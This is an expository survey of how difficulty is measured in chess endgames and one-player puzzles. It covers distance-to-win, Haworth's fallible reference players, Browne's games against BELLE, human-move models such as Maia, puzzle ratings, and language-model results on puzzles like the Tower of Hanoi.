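Andrist and Haworth, in *Deeper model endgame analysis*, calculated the same numbers for KBBKN, two bishops against a knight, without simulating any games. Starting from a distance of 31, the player with c = 20 needs an average of 97 moves in KQKR and 3,444 in KBBKN. The distance, competence and formula are the same, so the 35-fold gap must come from the moves available in each ending. KBBKN has many moves that are almost as good as the best one, and the player can hardly tell them apart. Distance alone therefore doesn't determine how hard a position is, even though it affects every choice this player makes.

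The player gets stuck at middle distances from the win, rather than at the longest ones. In KQKR the main barrier is between distances 17 and 26, and in KBBKN progress is also slowest at middle distances. This is probably because a player already at the maximum distance can't fall back any further.

### Browne against BELLE

In December 1978 the grandmaster Walter Browne agreed to play two KQKR games against BELLE, Ken Thompson's chess computer, which defended with a newly computed table of the ending. Browne had the queen. Both games started from the maximum distance of 31 moves, so he could waste 19 and still win before BELLE could claim a draw under the fifty-move rule.

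In the first game, on 19 December, Browne had a king on a8 and a queen on a5 against a king on f6 and a rook on e8. He wasted only one of his 19 spare moves in his first sixteen turns. He then lost ground on six moves in a row and was further from winning after move 22 than after move 16. After move 32 he needed 17 more moves and had 18 left. His next move, queen to h4, wasted two moves, so he no longer had enough left to force a win. Browne accepted a draw on move 45, with the win still 13 moves away.

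He prepared again using computer analysis of the first game. On 30 December he started with a king on c8 and a queen on d8 against a king on c3 and a rook on c4. He stalled at about the same stage but recovered. A small slip on move 44 used up the last of his 19 spare moves, and he captured the rook on move 50.

| After White's move | Distance in game 1 | Distance in game 2 | Moves left |
|---|---|---|---|
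| start | 31 | 31 | 50 |
| 16 | 16 | 17 | 34 |
| 22 | 20 | 17 | 28 |
| 32 | 17 | 14 | 18 |
| 33 | 18 | 14 | 17 |
| 44 | 14 | 6 | 6 |
| 50 | draw agreed on move 45 | 0 | 0 |

A plain error rate would miss nearly all of this. If we ignore the fifty-move rule, Browne had a forced win throughout both games, so he made no blunders in 95 moves. If we apply the rule, he made one, on move 33 of the first game. Haworth's annotations show 26 moves that were slower than the best available, adding 46 moves in total to the distance. Browne had difficulty making progress, which neither the blunder rate nor blunder potential measures.

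When several moves held out equally long, BELLE apparently picked one at random, although some were harder for a fallible opponent than others. On its twelfth move in the second game, BELLE could choose among four such rook moves. By Haworth's calculation, rook to f4 sets White back most if White's competence is below 16, rook to e4 if it is between 16 and 35, and rook to g4 if it is higher. The three resulting positions have the same distance, but which one is hardest depends on White's competence. Positions therefore can't be ranked in a single order of difficulty, even for this very simple family of players.

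According to Haworth, picking the most troublesome moves in the second game would have gained BELLE only about 0.26 moves on average. But Browne won with no moves to spare, so BELLE might have drawn that game too. Jansen had suggested that a defender might even benefit from choosing a slightly shorter loss that is harder for the opponent to find, but this probably wouldn't have worked against someone as good as Browne.

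### Estimating skill from moves

The same formula can be run in reverse to estimate a player's competence. Haworth started with 51 candidates for Browne's c, the whole numbers from 0 to 50, and considered them all equally likely. After each move, Bayes' rule updates their probabilities:

new probability of c ∝ old probability of c × chance that a player with this c makes the observed move.

The results are rescaled to add up to 1, and the estimate is the average of the candidates, weighted by probability.

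Suppose c is either 10 or 30, with equal probability, so the estimate starts at 20. The player chooses between a win in 20 and a win in 21. With κ near 0, the chance of choosing the faster win is 62% if c is 10 and 81% if c is 30. If the player chooses it, the probability that c = 30 rises from 50% to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.62) = 57%, and the estimate rises to 21.3. If the player chooses the slower win, that probability falls to 0.19/(0.19 + 0.38) = 33%, and the estimate falls to 16.6. A slip changes the estimate more than a good move does because strong players rarely slip. When all the available moves are equally good, as on Browne's first move, the estimate doesn't change.

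Browne's first fourteen moves pushed the estimates of his skill towards the ceiling of 50, and then a few slips brought them down sharply. Haworth and Andrist later repeated the calculation with more closely spaced candidates and κ = 1, and got 19.5 for the first game and 18.4 for the second. Browne received the higher rating for the game he failed to win because the method rates individual moves, not the result.

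This difference is too small to be meaningful. When Haworth and Andrist applied the method to their simulated player, whose true competence was 20, single games gave estimates from 14.7 to 40.7, with a standard deviation of 3.5. The average was 21.5, slightly too high, because the program started its estimate afresh with each game. When it carried the estimate over from game to game, the estimate came close to 20.

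A better check is to compare Browne's results with those expected of a player with his estimated competence. With c = 20 and a 12.67% chance of winning each game, such a player would win at least one game out of two about 24% of the time. Browne therefore did a bit better than expected from the estimate, but two games are too few to reject it.

Estimates for other players show how much c depends on the circumstances. Peter Svidler got 4.1 with the queen in the same ending, in a 2001 rapid game. He was under extreme time pressure and gave up 79 moves of distance. Jan Timman got 15.0 in KBBKN, but he had been able to consult extensively while the game was adjourned. Haworth and Andrist warn that the values are meaningful only relative to each other.

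### What the formula takes for granted

Haworth explicitly assumes that two wins become harder to tell apart as they get longer, which is why the player with c = 20 scores 87% at distance 10 and only 66% at distance 30. Such a player's trouble with long wins therefore follows from the formula and cannot be evidence that distance makes chess difficult.

Haworth also points out that his main proof, that a higher c never leads to a worse expected position after one move, works without this assumption. One could instead use the weight e^(−bd), where b takes the place of c. With b = 1.9, the player would choose the better move 87% of the time, whether the choice is between wins in 10 and 11 or wins in 30 and 31. Only data on real players can show which formula describes them better.

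Browne did not slip more often at greater distances in his own games. According to Haworth's annotations, he lost ground on 2 of his 24 moves from a distance above 20, and on 24 of his 71 moves from 20 or less. This is evidence about a person, but it is weak because it comes from one well-prepared player who may have known the early moves best.

Salant and Spenkuch's experiment, in which players misjudged more moves as distance grew, supports Haworth's assumption only indirectly. Their participants had to tell wins from draws and losses, whereas a reference player has to tell a quick win from a slightly slower one. The first task might well get harder with distance without the second getting harder in the same way.

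Anderson and colleagues found positions where stronger players blunder more often than weaker ones. The formula cannot reproduce this pattern, because a higher c never makes a blunder more likely. The blunder-potential model cannot reproduce it either.

### Models fitted to real games

Later models use much more data on human play, but they give up the tablebase. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, extended the idea of a reference player to the whole game, where no table exists. They replaced distance with the evaluations of Rybka 3, a leading engine of the time, which rates positions in units of a pawn. Let δ be how much worse a move is than the engine's first choice, after a correction that shrinks differences when one side is well ahead. Each move gets a value

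y = e^(−(δ/s)^c),

and if p₀ is the probability of the engine's first choice, the probability of any other move is p₀^(1/y). The model chooses p₀ so that all the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter s measures how sensitive a player is to small differences, with lower values for better players, and c measures how consistently the player avoids poor moves. This c is not on the same scale as Haworth's.

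Regan and Haworth fitted the two parameters to tournament games at each rating level from 1600 to 2700. Suppose a player in an even position has only two moves, and the engine rates one of them 0.65 pawns below the other. With the fitted values, a player rated 2700 would pick the weaker move 14% of the time and a player rated 1600 would pick it 25% of the time. In the actual games, players chose the engine's top-rated move 56.3% of the time at 2700 and 42.9% at 1600, and the rate changed fairly smoothly in between.

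These figures show that the quality of individual moves tracks ratings, but they don't measure errors against perfect play. Regan and Haworth estimated that Rybka, at the search depth they used, played at a strength of about 2650 to 2700, no higher than that of the best players whose moves it evaluated. They also left out positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead, which would exclude most positions like Browne's.

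The Maia models predict the moves people play, not the best moves. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the original Maia of 2020 as a set of neural networks, each trained to predict the moves of players in a particular rating range. Maia-2, from 2024, is a single network that takes the players' ratings as input. Maia-3, introduced in *Chessformer*, also takes the previous seven positions as input. Monroe and colleagues trained it on fast games from Lichess and compared several models on 884,049 positions.

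| Model | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| Allie, which reads a game as a sequence of moves | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

*Matilda* (2026), which combines Maia-3 with engine search, describes Maia-3 as the most accurate predictor of human moves so far. Perfect accuracy is impossible because, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out, even the same player doesn't always make the same move in the same position. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticizes counting exact matches because it ignores this variation. For estimating difficulty, accurate probabilities matter more than exact matches. If 30% of players miss a winning move, a useful model should give the other moves a total probability of 30%, even though its best guess will often be wrong.

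Maia and Maia-2 describe the typical player at a given rating, but researchers have also adapted such models to individuals. According to *Matilda*, retraining Maia on one player's games improved its predictions by 4 to 5 percentage points but took at least 5,000 games, while a newer method, Maia4All, needs only about 20. *Amadeus* (2026) cites work in which a program identified players from their moves alone. If players with the same rating differ this consistently, a position's difficulty probably also differs between them in ways that a single number for skill can't capture.

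A researcher could use Maia-3 to predict human moves in an endgame position and a tablebase to mark which are blunders. This would estimate the human error rate for positions that nobody has played. In very long wins, however, the model would have had almost no human examples to learn from, so there would be little reason to trust the estimate.

A model that imitates weak players may encode more chess knowledge than its moves suggest. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examines positions where Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating but finds the best move when set to a high one. It uses engine evaluations to identify the best move and defines a blunder as a move that lowers the engine's estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. Simple classifiers trained on the network's internal activity detected 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces,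 with about 96% accuracy at every rating setting. Retraining only the network's last layer raised its share of best moves at the lowest settings from 14.4% to 82.8%. The model's errors at a low setting therefore reflect the play it was trained to imitate, and don't show that the position is too hard for it.

| Model or study | Source of the predicted moves | Standard for judging a move |
|---|---|---|
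| Haworth, reference players | a formula applied to tablebase values and distances | perfect play |
| Anderson and colleagues | a formula fitted to human endgame moves | perfect play |
| Salant and Spenkuch | a theory of choice tested on human endgame moves | perfect play |
| Regan and Haworth | a formula fitted to human tournament moves | Rybka 3 |
| Monroe and colleagues, Maia-3 | a network trained on human moves | the move that the person played |
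| Jiao and colleagues, study of Maia-2 | a network trained on human moves | an engine |

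## When a long win is easy and a short win or a draw is hard

Suppose two players take turns removing 1, 2 or 3 stones from a pile of 4,001. The first player wins in 2,001 plies, nearly twice the length of the 549-move chess win, but the play is easy because the winner only has to take one stone and then always leave a multiple of four. Only one of the three legal moves keeps the win, so the blunder potential is two thirds on every turn except possibly the last, when it can be lower because only one or two stones may be left. Adding stones makes the win longer without making any single decision harder.

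A long win still gives a player more chances to make a mistake, even if no single move is difficult. If a player keeps the win with probability p on each turn and every error is final, the chance of still having the win after n turns is pⁿ. Someone who knows the rule but miscounts once in a thousand turns will win from 4,001 stones only about 37% of the time.

### A method that works and one that doesn't

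Mating a bare king takes up to 16 moves with a rook and up to 33 with a bishop and knight. Textbooks teach a method for both. The stronger side drives the bare king to the edge of the board and, with bishop and knight, on to a corner of the bishop's colour. In *Genetically Programmed Strategies For Chess Endgame*, Lassabe, Sanchez and colleagues describe programs that win with the rook by combining simple patterns that a chess expert defined, without a tablebase or exhaustive search.

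In KQKR, queen against rook, the side with the queen needs at most 31 moves to capture the rook or give mate. Judged by distance, this ending should be slightly easier than bishop and knight. In a 1977 book, grandmaster Ludek Pachman still called it simple for players who knew the correct method, but Walter Browne's trouble against BELLE soon cast doubt on that.

Jansen's 1992 doctoral thesis, *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search*, checked 24 master games with queen against rook against a tablebase. The players with the queen won every game, but 79 of their 245 moves were slower than the best available, and they lost an average of 0.72 moves per turn relative to perfect play. The players with the rook lost 0.83. These errors roughly cancelled out, so the queen won slightly faster than under perfect play, which probably explains the ending's reputation as an easy win. Against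 a perfect defender, the same masters would get only 0.28 moves closer to winning per turn. In fifty moves, they could expect to win only from positions where perfect play takes at most 14.

Difficulty therefore depends on how well the opponent defends, whereas distance always assumes perfect defence. *FinalGen revisited* (Müller and Haworth, 2019) analyses a 1989 game in which Sergei Tiviakov needed 143 plies to reach a clearly winning ending. Ten moves later, one inaccurate bishop move by his opponent shortened the remaining win by 96 plies.

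The masters in Jansen's sample did worst between about 7 and 15 moves from the win, where they lost ground about as fast as they gained it. They made fewer errors both closer to the win, where they could calculate to the end, and further away, where more moves are equally good and general principles work better. The exact pattern is uncertain because the 245 moves are spread over some thirty distances. Browne made most of his errors further out, between 14 and 20 moves from the win, and Jansen suggests he may have been able to calculate further than the average master.

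Common rules of thumb are least reliable when the win is a moderate number of moves away. For several of these rules, Jansen calculated how often a move that follows the rule is more likely than a random legal move to be the fastest win.

| Advice for the player with the queen | Positions where it beats a random choice |
|---|---|
| Give check | 58% |
| Leave only one or two replies that prolong the game | 39% |
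| Attack the rook | about 33% at distances above 10, far fewer below |
| Threaten to win within two to four moves | about 25% |

Each figure covers only positions where the player can follow the advice. Checks beat a random choice in most positions closer than 10 moves or further than 28 from the win, but not in between. On average, though, a check leaves the player closer to the win than a random move does. Jansen suggests that people learn such habits by playing other people, who, unlike a tablebase, overlook threats.

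Studying the ending helped only a little. One international master played a series of games against the table, read the chapters on the ending in endgame books, and then played more. His average loss fell from 1.08 to 0.91 moves per turn, which was not statistically significant. But in one of the later games, the rook's checks forced him into a position where he could repeat a four-move pattern that drove the king further back each time. He won from a distance of 15 and wasted just one move. Browne had used the same pattern to win his second game.

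### A shorter win that was harder to find

That master was one of seven people, from club players upwards, who played the side with the queen against Jansen's programs. The chess computer ChipTest also took part. Some of the programs always chose a defence that lasted as long as possible. Others could shorten the forced win by a few moves to reach positions where they predicted more human errors, based on habits such as a fondness for checks.

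In the first series of games, players wasted an average of 0.99 moves per turn against a program that always held out as long as possible, and 1.36 against one that could hasten its own loss by up to four moves at a time. The difference was statistically significant. The second program made the game harder by choosing positions in which it was closer to losing, but it did slightly worse overall because it gave up more moves than it gained from the players' extra errors.

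One position shows how this can happen. The international master had just given check, and the king had two reasonable squares, g6 and f6.

| Black's move | Distance to White's win | Fastest replies, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| King to g6 | 19 | 5 |
| King to f6 | 18 | 1 |

All five best replies to g6 create an immediate threat, so a player might find one by habit. The best reply to f6 is a quiet king move. The program chose f6, and the master played a queen move that made his win four moves longer. Jansen picked this example because it worked, but it is a clear case of a shorter win that is harder to find.

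### Errors that can be repaired

Jansen lists four properties that make a position harder, other things being equal: few correct moves, many moves that give up the win, inaccuracies with serious consequences, and a large distance. Distance alone does not measure the first three.

The difficulty of a win depends heavily on whether the player can repair errors. Suppose a win takes 20 moves and the player errs on 5% of turns. If every error throws away the win, the player wins about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If an error instead adds one move to the distance and a good move takes one off, the player gains an average of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 moves per turn and wins in about 22 moves.

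KQKR is close to the second case. On average, six to eight of the queen's 20 to 25 legal moves give up the win, but the masters avoided all of them, usually because the danger was obvious, such as leaving the queen where it could be captured. In KRKN, rook against knight, the defender mainly hopes for a mistake that turns the win into a draw. The longest win is four moves shorter than in KQKR, but trial games ended so quickly that Jansen tested people on 60 separate positions instead.

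Queen endings with pawns can leave even less room for error. In a 2018 game between Vidit Gujrathi and Erwin l'Ami, the result under perfect play switched between a win and a draw six times after only six pieces remained. Müller and Haworth counted thirteen points at which, after the most testing play, only one move kept the result.

An only move isn't always hard to find, though. Müller and Haworth call many of the only moves they mark "entirely obvious". The length of the win that follows doesn't determine how hard the move is to find either. ChessBase (2022) shows a position from a 1998 youth championship in which Black can force mate in 370 moves, but only by starting with rook to a2. An engine on a laptop chose this move after a minute, although it had not found the win and rated Black as only slightly better.

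Other long wins are baffling because they show no visible progress. In a 273-move win from the same article, White's king takes 129 moves to travel around the pawns, by way of h6, down to f2, and then has to go all the way back. A player who found the first half could easily conclude that it had achieved nothing.

### A draw that took thirty years to settle

Drawn positions have no distance to a win, but they can still be hard to play, as the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match shows. White, Anatoly Karpov, had a king on e3, a knight on e7 and pawns on a3, b4 and d4. Black, Garry Kasparov, had a king on c4, a bishop on g2 and a pawn on b5. It was Black's turn, and of his eleven legal moves, only bishop to h1 draws. Kasparov played bishop to b7 and lost, though White's win still included six moves that were each the only one to preserve it.

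According to Müller and Haworth, no other endgame position has inspired so many incorrect arguments. Roman Jiganchine found the answer in 2015. Müller and Haworth found it independently in 2017 with FinalGen, a program that solves individual endings in which neither side has more than one piece besides its king and pawns. The later op1 tables on Lichess give the same answer.

This position has a blunder potential of 10/11. At that value, the curve Anderson and colleagues fitted to top players gives an error rate of about 9%, yet experts who had years to analyse the position still got it wrong.

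### What puzzle ratings show

Lichess has a large collection of puzzles with difficulty ratings based on human attempts, which could help test whether longer mates are harder. It treats each attempt as a game between the player and the puzzle, which the puzzle wins if the player fails. The rating usually settles after 20 to 30 attempts. An appeal for volunteers on Lichess, by the organisers of a 2024 contest to predict these ratings, says that a mate in three is usually harder to find than a mate in one, but gives no figures.

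Zyśko, Ślęzak and colleagues' (2025) report on the follow-up contest, in *FedCSIS 2025 knowledgepit.ai Competition*, gives no correlation between mate length and rating either. The contest data include each puzzle's position, solution and rating, so the correlation would be easy to calculate.

Puzzle ratings would be hard to interpret, because a longer puzzle can be rated higher even if none of its moves is harder to find. A player who finds each move with a probability of 90% solves a one-move puzzle 90% of the time and a three-move puzzle about 73% of the time (0.9³). The standard Elo formula would rate the longer puzzle about 210 points higher. A useful analysis would compare the first moves of short and long mates and account for the number of sound moves.

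The contests suggest that models of human play help to predict how hard a puzzle is for people. In the 2025 contest, 42 teams predicted the ratings of 2,283 puzzles. The winning entry used Maia-2, the network trained to predict human moves, and most of the other leading teams also used models of human play. The winner's mean squared error was about 52,300, which corresponds to a typical error of 229 points. That is still a large error, because a player with a 50% chance of solving one puzzle has only a 21% chance of solving another rated 229 points higher. Predictions were worst for very easy and very hard puzzles.

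In a separate comparison, *Six dubious ways to estimate the difficulty of a chess puzzle*, Zyśko found that simple measures taken from a chess engine predicted puzzle ratings poorly. Guessing the median rating for every puzzle gave an average error of 361 points. The entropy of a neural network's move probabilities, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many moves, had a correlation of only −0.08 with the rating and barely reduced the average error, to 352. The best of the six methods used the success rates of engine runs and had an average error of 275 points.

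*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found significant correlations between human puzzle ratings and language models' success rates. People and language models therefore find some of the same puzzles hard, but the correlations don't show whether length is the reason.

### Looking for short rules in large tables

If difficulty depends on whether a short rule covers many positions, one could search the tables for such rules. Donald Michie, Ivan Bratko and others tried to express endgame databases in as few human-readable rules as possible. Michie and Bratko also used a measure called path efficiency, which Jansen describes. For a completed win against perfect defence, it is

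path efficiency = distance at the start / moves actually taken.

A simple method that takes 32 moves to win a position that can be won in 16 has an efficiency of 0.5, but it may be far easier to learn than the fastest win.

*Learning Long-Term Chess Strategies from Databases* (Sadikov and Bratko, 2006) applied this idea to endings that include KQKR. Its method automatically divides an ending into stages with different objectives and learns a separate way of evaluating positions for each stage, which a search program then uses to choose moves. The goal was to play like a human expert, reaching each objective reliably but not necessarily as fast as possible. Bratko and Matej Guid have also worked on estimating the difficulty of chess problems directly, in papers cited by *Predicting Chess Puzzle Difficulty with Transformers* (2024).

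Some tables may contain few short rules. Jansen took one KQKR position and marked each square with the length of the win if the queen stood there. Some patterns were clear, but many of the numbers looked random, and he saw no explanation for them shorter than a large part of the search tree. Good rules also have exceptions, such as a position Lichess gives from a game between Peter Leko and Alexander Beliavsky played in 2000. Players would normally expect a draw because of the colour of Black's bishop, but White could have won.

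Measuring difficulty by the length of the shortest winning rule, rather than the length of the win, would require specifying what the solver knows, because the rule's length depends on the concepts it may use. For example, "Leave a multiple of four" is short only for a player who can already divide.

### What distance may still measure

Distance is more plausible as a measure of how far ahead a solver without a rule must look. Jansen notes that the time needed to prove a win by search generally grows exponentially with distance. In KQKR, Black has about 15 legal moves per turn. Even if White's best move is known each time, proving a five-move win means checking about 15⁴ ≈ 51,000 lines, and a ten-move win about 15⁹ ≈ 38 billion. A program that remembers the positions it has examined can avoid most of this work, since the whole table has only about two million entries for each side to move.

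A solver can also stop searching when it reaches a position it recognises as decided. Let R be the set of these positions, including the finished ones. The lookahead needed for a proof is then the distance to R, which retrograde analysis can compute by starting from R. If R contains only finished positions, this is the ordinary distance. A stone player who recognises multiples of four needs to look only one ply ahead from any winning pile. The ordinary distance is therefore the most lookahead a solver can need, and how much less it needs depends on which unfinished positions it recognises.

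Some of the evidence from KQKR fits this account. The endgame books that Jansen checked were mostly right about positions less than 10 moves from the win and contained serious errors about positions farther away, though only two of their positions were more than about 12 moves away. The masters' errors also fell sharply at distances of 8 or less. But limited lookahead doesn't explain why they also made fewer errors at the longest distances.

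A cleaner test would use games that have no rule to learn. Jansen generated small games of this kind by connecting positions at random, and solved them by retrograde analysis. One could select positions with different distances but the same number of legal moves, the same share of blunders and equally serious errors. If distance measures the lookahead needed, a program that searches 10 plies ahead should play perfectly up to about that distance and make mistakes beyond it. Searching 20 plies ahead should raise this threshold by about 10 plies.

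One could disguise the stone game for human players by replacing the numbers with arbitrary symbols and listing the legal moves. Players who don't know the rule should make more errors as the distance grows, up to the limit of their lookahead. Once players have learned which symbols to aim for, their error rate per move should no longer depend on distance.

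## Shortest-solution length as a difficulty scale for puzzles

A one-player puzzle has no opponent who can delay the win. The distance of a position is the number of moves in its shortest solution, and one rule covers every position:

d = 1 + the smallest d among the positions one move away,

with d = 0 for the solved position. Puzzles are therefore a cleaner test of distance than chess endings, where a win can be long on paper and short against a weak defender. Researchers have also timed people and tested language models on puzzles whose shortest solutions they knew.

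### Searching outwards from the goal

Because a puzzle has no opponent, retrograde analysis reduces to breadth-first search from the goal, which marks every position one move away, then every new position one move from those, and so on. If some moves cannot be undone, the search has to follow them backwards.

The Tower of Hanoi is small enough to work through by hand. Discs of different sizes sit on three pegs, and the player has to bring the whole stack from one peg to another, moving one top disc at a time and never putting a disc on a smaller one. With two discs and pegs A, B and C, there are nine positions. If the goal is to have both discs on C, the search goes like this:

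| Distance | Positions (peg of the small disc, peg of the large disc) |
|---|---|
| 0 | CC |
| 1 | AC, BC |
| 2 | AB, BA |
| 3 | AA, BB, CA, CB |

The usual start, AA, is three moves from the goal. With n discs, the largest disc can move only after all the others are stacked on the spare peg. The solver has to stack them there, move the largest disc, and stack them again on top of it, so the length of the shortest solution is L(n) = 2 × L(n − 1) + 1. Since L(1) = 1, L(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

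| Puzzle | Positions | Longest distance to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, 10 discs | 59,049 | 1,023 moves |
| 15-puzzle (15 sliding tiles in a 4×4 frame) | 1.0 × 10¹³ | 80 moves |
| Rubik's Cube | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 20 turns |

Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) calls the figure for the cube by its popular name, God's number. A half turn of a face counts as one move in that figure. Counting it as two quarter turns would change the distances, so puzzles also need a convention for counting moves.

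Counting the possible sequences of turns shows that most cube positions are nearly 20 turns from solved. There are 18 possible first turns, and 15 for each later turn if the solver never turns the same face twice in a row. That makes about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ sequences of up to 16 turns, less than a fifth of the number of positions. More than four fifths of positions therefore need at least 17 turns, though counting alone cannot show that 20 are always enough.

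Blunder potential can't measure the difficulty of these three puzzles. The player can undo any move, so no move makes the puzzle unsolvable and the blunder potential is zero in every position. It isn't zero in Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes through a maze but can't pull them, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there.

### A thousand easy moves and twenty hard ones

Solving the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs takes 1,023 moves, but a program for it needs only a few lines: it moves nine discs to the spare peg by the same method, moves the largest, and moves the nine back on top. An even simpler rule works by hand. The smallest disc moves one peg along on every other turn, always in the same direction, and on the turns in between the player makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disc alone. The rule works for any number of discs, but the direction depends on whether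 that number is odd or even.

A cube 20 turns from solved has a solution about a fiftieth as long, but nobody knows a comparably short rule for finding it. There are about 4 × 10²³ sequences of 20 turns that never turn the same face twice in a row, so a solver who just tried them would have almost no chance. People solve cubes with memorized methods, but those take far more than 20 turns.

Solution length, the number of moves available at each step and the length of the shortest rule are separate quantities, and which of them matters depends on how the solver works. Solution length matters to someone carrying out a known rule by hand, because each move is another chance to make a mistake. Both solution length and the number of available moves matter to someone who searches, because each extra move multiplies the work by the number of alternatives. A programmer mainly needs to find the rule,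 and extra moves only add running time.

*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) also separates these quantities. It explains how well sequence models can learn a puzzle in terms of the number of available actions, the growth of the solution length, and a third property, "transition locality".

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a critique of an Apple study of language models, argues that solution length measures mechanical execution, not how hard a problem is to solve. It gives the Tower of Hanoi a branching factor of 1, which is right for someone who already knows the rule. But branching can depend on what the solver knows, and a newcomer must choose among three legal moves in nearly every position, two with the smallest disc and one with another.

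### Any solution or the shortest one

The length of the shortest solution may also be a poor measure of how hard it is to find a solution of any length. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of labelled blocks by moving one top block at a time. If there is room on the table, the player can always unstack everything and build the target from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block. But the *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* points out that finding the shortest solution is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on all large cases.

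A test by Sakana AI gives an idea of how much longer it takes to find shorter solutions to the Rubik's Cube. Sakana asked five AI systems, once each, to write a program that solves any cube without using existing cube software, then ran the programs on 300 scrambled cubes. Three programs solved all 300, and two crashed before solving any. The program by Fugu-Ultra, a system that coordinates several frontier models, averaged 19.72 turns and 72.6 seconds per cube. The program by Fugu, a faster related system, averaged about one and a half more turns (21.15) but took only 1.9 seconds, about 38 times less.

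The average of 19.72 turns doesn't show how close the solutions came to optimal, because the report doesn't give the length of the shortest solution for each test cube. Sakana AI describes the average as close to optimal because no cube needs more than 20 turns, but a given test cube may need fewer. *CubeBench* (2025), a test of language models on the cube, handles this better by dividing the number of moves a model makes by the length of the shortest solution. This ratio is the reciprocal of Michie and Bratko's path efficiency.

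### How long people take

In 1985 the psychologists Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon compared versions of the Tower of Hanoi with different stories. In one, monsters change the sizes of the globes they are holding. The positions and moves correspond one to one, so every version has the same shortest-solution length and the same number of choices at each step. But people took up to 16 times as long on the hardest version as on the easiest, the original with discs and pegs. Researchers later attributed much of the difference to working memory, because some stories make it harder to keep track of which moves are allowed.

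The size of the effect depends on the set-up. In later experiments, people solved the puzzles on a computer screen instead of with paper and pencil while thinking aloud, and the gap between easy and hard versions was much smaller. But no measure computed from the positions and moves, including distance and blunder potential, can explain any of the gap, because the positions and moves are identical in the easy and hard versions.

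Jarušek and Pelánek (2011), in *What Determines Difficulty of Transport Puzzles?*, instead kept the presentation fixed and varied the positions. Several hundred people, mostly university students, solved three kinds of puzzle on a website. In Rush Hour, the player slides cars back and forth on a crowded 6×6 grid until a red car can get out. The Sokoban puzzles all had four boxes. In the Replacement puzzle, the player turns one short string of symbols into another using three replacement rules.

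| | Rush Hour | Sokoban | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of puzzles | 45 | 35 | 40 |
| Positions per puzzle | 600–80,000 | 3,000–36,000 | 10–120 |
| Median time, easiest puzzle | 15 seconds | 28 seconds | 34 seconds |
| Median time, hardest puzzle | 11 minutes | 56 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Rank correlation of time with shortest solution | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Rank correlation of time with simulated solver | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

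Ranking the puzzles by the length of their shortest solution matched their difficulty very well for Rush Hour, only moderately for Sokoban and poorly for the Replacement puzzles. The number of positions had no significant correlation with difficulty. A Replacement puzzle with at most 120 positions could still take people minutes to solve.

The last row of the table comes from a simulated solver much like Haworth's fallible chess players. At distance d from the goal, the solver gives each move that gets closer a weight of d + B and every other move a weight of d, then picks a move at random with probability proportional to its weight. If B = 25 and only one of four moves gets closer, the solver picks that move 33% of the time at distance 50 and 67% of the time at distance 5. A puzzle's difficulty is the average number of moves the solver needs to reach the goal.

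This solver uses the same distances but also accounts for what lies off the shortest path. Jarušek and Pelánek illustrate the difference with two small networks that have the same number of positions and connections and the same distance from start to goal. In one, every route leads to the goal, while in the other, each wrong turn sends the solver a long way back. For Sokoban, adding a preference for moves that bring boxes visibly nearer to their targets raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.73.

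It isn't clear why plain length did so well in Rush Hour. Jarušek and Pelánek suggest that people can plan ahead because the moves are easy to picture, and that all of the moves can be undone, unlike those in the other two puzzles. The solving times also differed more clearly between the Rush Hour puzzles, which makes any measure look better. These explanations remain guesses because they rest on only three kinds of puzzle.

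Jarušek and Pelánek (2010) note in *Difficulty Rating of Sokoban Puzzle* that the Sokoban puzzles that are hard for people differ from those that are hard for computers. They analysed 2,000 solved puzzles and 785 hours of play.

### Language models and The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known test of language models on such puzzles is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). *The Illusion of Thinking* tested four puzzles, each at increasing sizes, on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. Any valid solution of the Tower of Hanoi counted, even if it wasn't the shortest.

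The other puzzles were Blocks World, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a line with one free space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there.

| Puzzle and size | Shortest solution | Result |
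|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, 5 discs | 31 moves | Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always right |
| Tower of Hanoi, 7 or 8 discs | 127 or 255 moves | models begin to collapse |
| Tower of Hanoi, 8 discs | 255 moves | DeepSeek-R1 right 18.2% of the time |
| Checker Jumping, 4 of each colour | 24 moves | collapse |
| River Crossing, 3 pairs | 11 moves | mostly collapse |

Accuracy fell as solutions got longer within each type of puzzle, but solution length did not predict accuracy across types. Models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that take about a hundred moves, but consistently failed at River Crossing and Checker Jumping puzzles that take a small fraction as many.

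A model that solves a 127-move puzzle half the time, and is equally likely to err on each move, makes about one mistake every 184 moves. At that rate it would solve an 11-move puzzle 94% of the time. Each move in River Crossing must therefore be much harder for the models than a move in the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training, which is plausible but untested.

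They concluded that reasoning models have fundamental limits, partly because the models wrote less reasoning once the puzzles became very hard. Critics raised several objections, and the revised paper answers some of them.

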